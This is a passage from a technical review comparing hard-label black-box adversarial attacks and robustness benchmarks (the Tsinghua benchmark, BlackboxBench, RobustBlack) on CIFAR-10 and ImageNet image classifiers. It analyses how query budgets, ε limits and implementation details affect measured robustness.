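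It is unclear whether the ImageNet difference shrinks beyond 1,000 queries. RayS's success rate on the standard network rises another 10.5 points by 5,000 queries, reaching 100%. On the adversarially trained network, ADBA's success rate is 45.0% at both 500 and 1,000 queries, and fixed DPAttack's is 50.5% at both. Either progress had stopped by 500 queries, or the paper reports the same runs twice. If progress had stopped, the difference under ADBA would level off at about 55 points. On CIFAR-10, Garcia and colleagues found that the difference under RayS shrank slightly after 4,000 queries, though they measured it in accuracy.

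That distinction matters on ImageNet, where adversarial training greatly lowers clean accuracy. Chen and Gu report 76.2% clean accuracy for their standard ResNet-50. If the standard network here is similar, its accuracy after 1,000 queries is about 8% under RayS and 61% under HopSkipJump. The paper doesn't give the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy. If it were 60%, that network's accuracy would fall to 33% under RayS and 54% under HopSkipJump. The 45-point difference under RayS would shrink to 25, and the standard network would be 7 points more accurate under HopSkipJump. The standard network would be more accurate under HopSkipJump whenever the other network's clean accuracy was below about 68%.

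### Some standard networks look almost as robust

The ImageNet comparison is between two different architectures, and results for other standard networks show how much that can matter. These are ADBA's success rates within 500 queries at ε = 0.05:

| Network | Training | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | standard | 89.0% |
| ResNet-50 | standard | 87.5% |
| ViT-B/32 | standard | 75.5% |
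| ConvNeXt-Base | standard | 72.5% |
| SwinV2-T | standard | 52.0% |
| DeiT-B | standard | 49.5% |
| WideResNet-50 | adversarial | 45.0% |

DeiT-B is a transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. Using DeiT-B instead of the ResNet-50 as the standard network would reduce the difference from 42.5 points to 4.5, which is within sampling error. The order reverses with 50 queries, where ADBA succeeded on only 4.5% of images for both DeiT-B and ConvNeXt-Base. On the adversarially trained network, it had succeeded on about 23% by query 58.

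This doesn't mean that ordinary transformers are robust. On ViT-B/32, another transformer, ADBA's success rate rose from 75.5% at 500 queries to 100% at 10,000. The search is just slower on some architectures, so they look robust when the query budget is small.

A fair comparison would use one architecture trained both ways. The WideResNet-50 and ResNet-50 are similar, so architecture probably doesn't explain most of the 45-point difference, but the paper doesn't test a standard WideResNet-50 to confirm this. On CIFAR-10, the standard networks are a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16, and the missing ε adds another uncertainty. If the adversarially trained network was tested at a limit of 8/255 and the standard ones at 0.05, part of the apparent 73-point difference under RayS comes from the smaller limit, which makes attacks harder.

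### Why does HopSkipJump fail on ImageNet?

The HopSkipJump row conflicts with the attack's original results. Chen and colleagues attacked a standard ResNet-50 and reported these median ℓ∞ distances:

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 0.262 | 0.234 | 0.030 |
| OPT | 0.287 | 0.271 | 0.248 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.057 | 0.017 | 0.007 |

With a median of 0.017 after 5,000 queries, the success rate at the much larger limit of 0.05 must have been well above 50%. Later experiments with the same architecture at 0.05 found nothing of the kind:

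| Experiment | Budget | HopSkipJump | RayS | Median queries per success, HopSkipJump | Median queries per success, RayS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Gu | 10,000 | 19.9% | 99.8% | 183 | 296 |
| Wang and colleagues | 10,000 | 12.7% | 98.8% | 401 | 721 |
| Liu and colleagues | 5,000 | 21.0% | 100% | 149 | 263 |

The original sample had only 100 images from ten classes, and those classes may have been easier than average. But sampling error on 100 images is at most 5 points, and the gap is more than 30. The networks may also differ, since ResNet-50 models can have different trained weights. Different weights might explain why RayS needed more than twice as many queries in Wang and colleagues' experiment as in the other two, but they can't explain why HopSkipJump fails on networks where RayS succeeds almost every time.

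Judging by the query counts, HopSkipJump seems to have stalled in the later runs. Chen and Gu suggest that it is efficient on the most vulnerable images and ineffective on the rest, but half of its successes came within the first 183 queries of a 10,000-query budget, which is enough for only one or two iterations. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the success rate hardly changed between 500 and 5,000 queries, whereas in the original experiment the median distance fell by more than two thirds between 1,000 and 5,000.

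Two other results suggest the stall comes from the implementation or its settings. In Chen and Gu's CIFAR-10 experiment, HopSkipJump succeeded almost every time and easily beat Sign-OPT, but on their ImageNet ResNet-50 its success rate was 19.9%, compared with 36.0% for Sign-OPT. The order was the same on Inception V3, at 23.7% and 39.9%. In Ma and colleagues' Tangent Attack experiments, HopSkipJump's mean ℓ∞ distance on a standard Inception-v4 was 0.048 after 10,000 queries, which is much closer to the original result than to a 20% success rate at 0.05.

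Rounding error is one possible cause. HopSkipJump estimates the boundary's orientation from tiny random probes, and Chen and colleagues set the probe length to the current distance D divided by the number of values d. Each probe spreads its length over all d values, so a typical value changes by about

$$\frac{D}{d\sqrt{d}}$$

For an ImageNet image at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.3, this is about 5 × 10⁻⁹. Neural networks usually run in single precision, where neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so adding the probe would leave all but the darkest pixels unchanged. The network would then return the same class for nearly every probe, and the direction estimate would be mostly noise.

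The same calculation gives about 2 × 10⁻⁶ for a CIFAR-10 image at that distance and about 5 × 10⁻⁷ for an ImageNet image at an ℓ2 distance of 30, both of which survive rounding. So rounding could explain why the attack works on CIFAR-10, and in ℓ2 on ImageNet, but stalls in ℓ∞ on ImageNet. If so, the original run and Ma and colleagues' run must have avoided the problem, perhaps with longer probes or higher precision. Running the attack in double precision on the same images would be a simple test of this hypothesis.

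HopSkipJump succeeded less often in Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test than in Chen and colleagues', and rounding doesn't explain the difference. On the standard ResNet-18, Liu and colleagues found that it succeeded on 49.5% of images at 1,000 queries and 53.5% at 4,000, at ε = 0.05. Chen and colleagues had reached about 70% with 1,000 queries at the smaller limit of 8/255, on a different ResNet. Liu and colleagues changed the number of probes per estimate, because with the default of 100 the attack can't make progress on a budget of fewer than 100 queries. Fewer probes give noisier estimates, which may have hurt the attack at larger budgets.

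At 1,000 queries, HopSkipJump succeeded on 20.5% of the standard network's images and 10.5% of the adversarially trained network's, a difference of 10 points. If it had worked on ImageNet as originally reported, it would have succeeded on a little under half of the standard network's images. The difference would then have been about 35 points, assuming the same 10.5% rate on the adversarially trained network. But a working version would probably do better on the adversarially trained network too, so the true difference for HopSkipJump is unknown.

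## Two benchmarks that run many attacks on the same networks

Nearly all the results so far come from papers that introduce an attack, and each used its own networks, limits and code. HopSkipJump's success rate on a standard ImageNet ResNet-50 varied widely between papers. A benchmark removes some of this variation by running many attacks on the same networks with the same code. Two large benchmarks cover hard-label attacks: one from Tsinghua University, published in 2020, and BlackboxBench, from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen.

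### The Tsinghua benchmark

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, by Dong, Fu and colleagues, tests 15 attacks on 16 networks, eight for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet. Each group includes one standard network: a ResNet-56 for CIFAR-10 and an Inception v3 for ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 group also includes a PGD-trained network, apparently the one from Mądry's group, and a network trained with TRADES.

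Only two of the attacks, Boundary Attack and Evolutionary Attack, are hard-label. Both minimise ℓ2 distance. Evolutionary Attack adapts its random steps according to which earlier ones succeeded. The ℓ2 limit on CIFAR-10 was 1.0, twice the usual 0.5. On ImageNet, the limit was a typical change of 0.032 per colour value, or an ℓ2 distance of 16.4 for Inception v3's images.

Dong and colleagues plot accuracy against the number of queries for these two attacks, but give no table of values or maximum number of queries. If the ResNet-56 behaves like the standard network in the Tangent Attack paper, the Boundary Attack needs between 5,000 and 10,000 queries to cut its accuracy in half.

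According to Dong and colleagues, the defences behave much the same under hard-label attacks as under score-based ones, for which the paper does give figures. The score-based attacks could make up to 20,000 queries per image. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255:

| Network | Clean | BIM (white-box) | NATTACK (scores) | SPSA (scores) | BIM images from another network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
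| Standard ResNet-56 | 92.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 70.3% |
| PGD-trained | 87.3% | 48.3% | 48.6% | 61.1% | 70.2% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 56.8% | 55.8% | 64.9% | 72.2% |
| Convex | 66.3% | 34.3% | 33.1% | 39.7% | 56.7% |
| RSE | 86.1% | 23.5% | 48.6% | 78.7% | 60.0% |
| ADP | 94.1% | 12.2% | 2.4% | 9.7% | 71.4% |
| JPEG | 80.9% | 3.2% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 58.9% |
| DeepDefense | 79.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 58.8% |

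NATTACK learns a probability distribution around the image, and most samples from it fool the network. Convex is a training method that comes with a proof of robustness for some images. RSE adds random noise inside the network and averages several predictions. ADP combines three networks trained to make different mistakes. JPEG compresses each image before it reaches the standard network. DeepDefense penalises short distances to the decision boundary during training.

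With 20,000 queries and access to class scores, NATTACK lowers the PGD-trained network's accuracy almost exactly as much as the white-box attack does. NES, another score-based attack, is less effective and leaves accuracy at 65.5%. All of these attacks reduce the standard network's accuracy to zero, so a weaker attack makes adversarial training look better. The difference between the two networks is 48 points under BIM and 66 under NES.

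The robustness gain was, if anything, smaller under NES than under BIM. BIM's median distances were 0.002 on the standard network and 0.030 on the PGD-trained one, a 15-fold gain. For NES they were 0.004 and 0.048, a 12-fold gain. The standard network's distances have only one significant figure, so the difference between the two gains may be due to rounding. Even if it is real, it does not resemble the collapse in the gain that the ImageNet experiments found with labels alone.

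### Rankings that depend on ε

The Tsinghua paper mainly recommends plotting whole curves, because which of two networks is more accurate can depend on ε or the number of iterations. Under white-box attacks, TRADES is more accurate than the PGD-trained network at an ε of 0.05 but less accurate at 0.15. So TRADES seems to have more images that are over 0.05 from the decision boundary, but fewer that are over 0.15 from it. An ε of 0.15 is nearly five times the limit used in training, so this reversal matters little in practice.

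It is more worrying when extra iterations reverse the ranking of two networks. After one gradient step at 8/255, ADP has 56.0% accuracy, the same as the PGD-trained network, and Convex has 36.6%. After BIM's repeated small steps, ADP falls to 12.2% and Convex to 34.3%.

Limiting an attack's queries has much the same effect as reducing ε. On a flat boundary, an attack whose direction has cosine c with the shortest route reaches the boundary at 1/c times the shortest distance. If c is the same for every image, the attack succeeds on the same fraction of images at ε as a perfect attack would at cε. With 1,000 random probes on CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 limit of 1.0 acts like a limit of 0.41.

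Two networks whose accuracy curves cross can thus swap ranks as the budget grows, even if the attack works equally well on both. If an attack found ℓ∞ distances three times too long, TRADES would rank first at 0.15, where the PGD-trained network ranks first under white-box attacks.

### BlackboxBench

*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) implements 29 query attacks. Thirteen are hard-label, including Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump, Sign-OPT, GeoDA and RayS. The networks include five adversarially trained ones, two for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet. Untargeted attacks could make up to 10,000 queries per image, with perturbations limited to 0.03 in ℓ∞ and 3 in ℓ2.

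The paper doesn't give hard-label success rates on the adversarially trained networks at each budget. It refers readers to an online leaderboard for complete tables. Its own analysis of defences covers only *targeted* ℓ∞ attacks with up to 100,000 queries, on two adversarially trained ImageNet ResNets, and describes the results in round numbers:

- RayS and Sign Flip Attack succeeded on more than 70% of images. Sign Flip Attack, from *Boosting Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, randomly flips the signs of a few entries in the current change.
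- Three attacks built on HopSkipJump, which draw their probes from fewer dimensions, reached about 40%.
- OPT and Sign-OPT often failed on every image.

The order fits the RayS experiments, but the 70% is surprisingly high. Each attack had to make the network predict a class from the middle of its ranking, which is far harder than causing just any error. In the 2026 test at 1,000 queries, the best untargeted attacks succeeded on only 27% of images at the same ε, on a network trained at 8/255. Even a hundred times more queries seem unlikely to make up for the harder task.

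The choice of networks may explain part of it. One of the two was trained with a fast form of adversarial training that limited changes to 1/255, so the attacks could make changes more than seven times as large as those it had trained on. The other may have been trained against ℓ2 changes, since the paper lists both an ℓ2 and an ℓ∞ version from the same source. Both explanations are uncertain, and the 70% can't be used to estimate how a network trained at 8/255 would do.

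Converting the CIFAR-10 success rates to accuracies could also introduce errors, because the clean accuracies listed for the two adversarially trained networks are probably robust accuracies. The paper lists 60.75% and 62.80%, while a similar network in the transfer experiments has a clean accuracy of 89.69%.

Zheng and colleagues also compare adversarial training with RND, a defence that adds random noise to every submitted image. RND mostly made attacks slower, whereas adversarial training made them fail more often. The attacks that succeeded against adversarial training needed about as many queries as on the standard ResNet-50. As in the 2026 test, though, these counts leave out the hardest images because they cover only successful attacks.

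### Images far from the boundary

Zheng and colleagues recorded how many queries each attack needed for each of 1,000 images on the standard ResNet-50. Some images were hard for every attack. In plots of the decision boundary around a few examples, the hard images were in the middle of large regions of a single class, and the easy ones were near small, fragmented regions.

The flat-boundary calculation predicts the same thing and shows how steep the effect is. Solving it for the number of random probes B gives

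$$B \geq \frac{\pi d/2}{(\varepsilon/r)^2 - 1}$$

where r is the boundary distance and d the number of colour values. For a CIFAR-10 image and an ℓ2 limit of 1.0:

| True boundary distance | Probes needed |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | about 50 |
| 0.25 | 320 |
| 0.50 | 1,600 |
| 0.75 | 6,200 |
| 0.90 | 21,000 |

All of these images have adversarial examples within the limit, and a good white-box attack should find them. An attacker with 1,000 queries finds them only for the images in the first two rows. Adversarial training moves many images to lower rows, where attacks need more queries but can still succeed, so a test with a small query budget overstates robustness on those images.

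### Do smooth boundaries help or hinder the attacker?

Zheng and colleagues ran the same analysis on five standard ImageNet architectures. ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 resisted most query attacks better than ResNet-50 and VGG-19 did, and Inception v3 sometimes did nearly as well as the best two. In the boundary plots, ResNet-50 and VGG-19 had fragmented class regions, while the other three had larger, more continuous ones. Zheng and colleagues conclude that continuous boundaries make a network harder to attack.

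Their measure of difficulty is the average number of queries per success divided by the success rate, so networks that differ in robustness can get the same score. An attack that breaks 10% of images on one network with 100 queries each scores 1,000, and so does an attack that breaks every image on another network with 1,000 queries each. If the query budget was large enough, the first network might be robust, but the second certainly isn't.

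This conclusion is compatible with Rahmati and colleagues' argument that flat boundaries help an attacker who sees only labels, because the two claims concern different properties. Rahmati and colleagues describe low curvature around a boundary point, which makes the shortest direction easier to estimate, whereas Zheng and colleagues describe a class region that isn't broken into pieces, which leaves fewer wrong classes nearby. A network can have both properties, and then its boundary is further away but easier to follow once the attacker has found it.

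The plots that compare architectures show a flat slice of input space through three randomly chosen photographs. Unrelated ImageNet photographs are typically more than 100 apart in ℓ2 distance, while the nearest error on a standard ResNet-50 is around 0.2 from the original photograph. The plots therefore show almost nothing about curvature at the distances where an attack finishes, though they may show something about the region where a hard-label attack starts.

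So the plots don't refute the flatness argument. They also don't establish that continuity slows the attacks down, because the architectures may simply differ in boundary distance. Comparing networks with equal white-box distances but different degrees of fragmentation could separate the effects of distance and continuity.

### Do white-box and hard-label tests rank networks alike?

Hard-label attacks differ in how accurately they rank networks by robustness. With 40,000 queries, RayS ranked eleven adversarially trained networks in nearly the same order as AutoAttack did, while HopSkipJump ranked TRADES and the PGD-trained network in the wrong order.

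In the Tsinghua table, the seven networks other than RSE rank in the same order under SPSA as under BIM, with the standard network and DeepDefense tied at zero. Matching the order is easy because most of the gaps are large. TRADES and the PGD-trained network, the closest pair with any robustness, are 8.5 points apart under BIM and 3.8 under SPSA.

RSE ranks fourth under BIM, with 23.5% accuracy, and first under SPSA, with 78.7%. White-box attackers can average the gradient over many random draws of the noise. A query-based attacker gets a noisy answer each time, and near the boundary the noise can determine the predicted class. If one answer in ten is wrong there, ten consecutive steps of a binary search are all correct only 35% of the time. Dong and colleagues found that RSE also resists hard-label attacks.

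The same disagreement appears on ImageNet. The most robust network under white-box attacks is an adversarially trained ResNet-152 with added denoising layers. Under score-based and hard-label attacks, two randomised defences have the highest accuracy in most cases. One only resizes and pads the image at random before classifying it with an Inception v3, and its clean accuracy is within one percentage point of the standard network's. A hard-label ranking that mixes randomised and non-randomised networks therefore shouldn't count as a ranking of robustness.

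ADP has the opposite problem, because its white-box accuracy is too high. It keeps 12.2% accuracy under BIM, the white-box attack, but only 2.4% under NATTACK. Croce and colleagues built a check for this into AutoAttack, which prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below what the gradient attacks reached.

White-box and query attacks also give different results for standard architectures. In the BlackboxBench transfer experiments, white-box attacks brought all 12 standard networks, including transformers, close to zero accuracy, while query attacks with 10,000 queries rank ViT-B/16 well above ResNet-50. The query ranking mostly reflects how slow each network is to attack. Dong and colleagues would count that slowness as a kind of resistance, since they call a network that is fooled after 100 iterations more resistant than one fooled after 10. A slower attack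 takes more effort, but slowness is not the same as robust accuracy.

### Attacks borrowed from other networks

*RobustBlack* (2024) compares AutoAttack with 14 black-box attacks on robust ImageNet networks. The networks that did better against AutoAttack generally also did better against the black-box attacks, which suggests that defences tuned against AutoAttack aren't merely overfitted to it. Most of the black-box attacks were transfer attacks, which make adversarial images on a substitute network and submit them to the target, so the result is weak evidence about attacks that search using the labels the target returns.

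The trend also does not hold among the four best networks, on which AutoAttack succeeded between 25.48% and 27.14% of the time. The network that best resisted AutoAttack resisted black-box attacks less well than the other three. It combines a robust network with a standard one, and *RobustBlack* attributes the weakness to the standard network, because the substitutes used in black-box attacks often resemble standard networks.

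Transfer attacks are also very weak here. MI-FGSM, a transfer attack that adds momentum to BIM, succeeded on 0.49% of images against a robust ConvNeXt-L, compared with 25.95% for AutoAttack.

Adversarial training can appear to help a great deal or not at all against transfer attacks, depending on the substitute network. One set of CIFAR-10 results on the BlackboxBench leaderboard uses a standard ResNet-50 as the substitute to attack two WRN-28-10 networks, one standard and one adversarially trained. The strongest attack succeeds on 98.0% of images for the standard network and 5.1% for the adversarially trained one. The last column of the Tsinghua table uses TRADES, an adversarially trained network, as the substitute for every network except TRADES itself. In that column, the standard and PGD-trained networks score 70.3% and 70.2%, and the seven networks attacked from TRADES rank in exactly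 the order of their clean accuracy.
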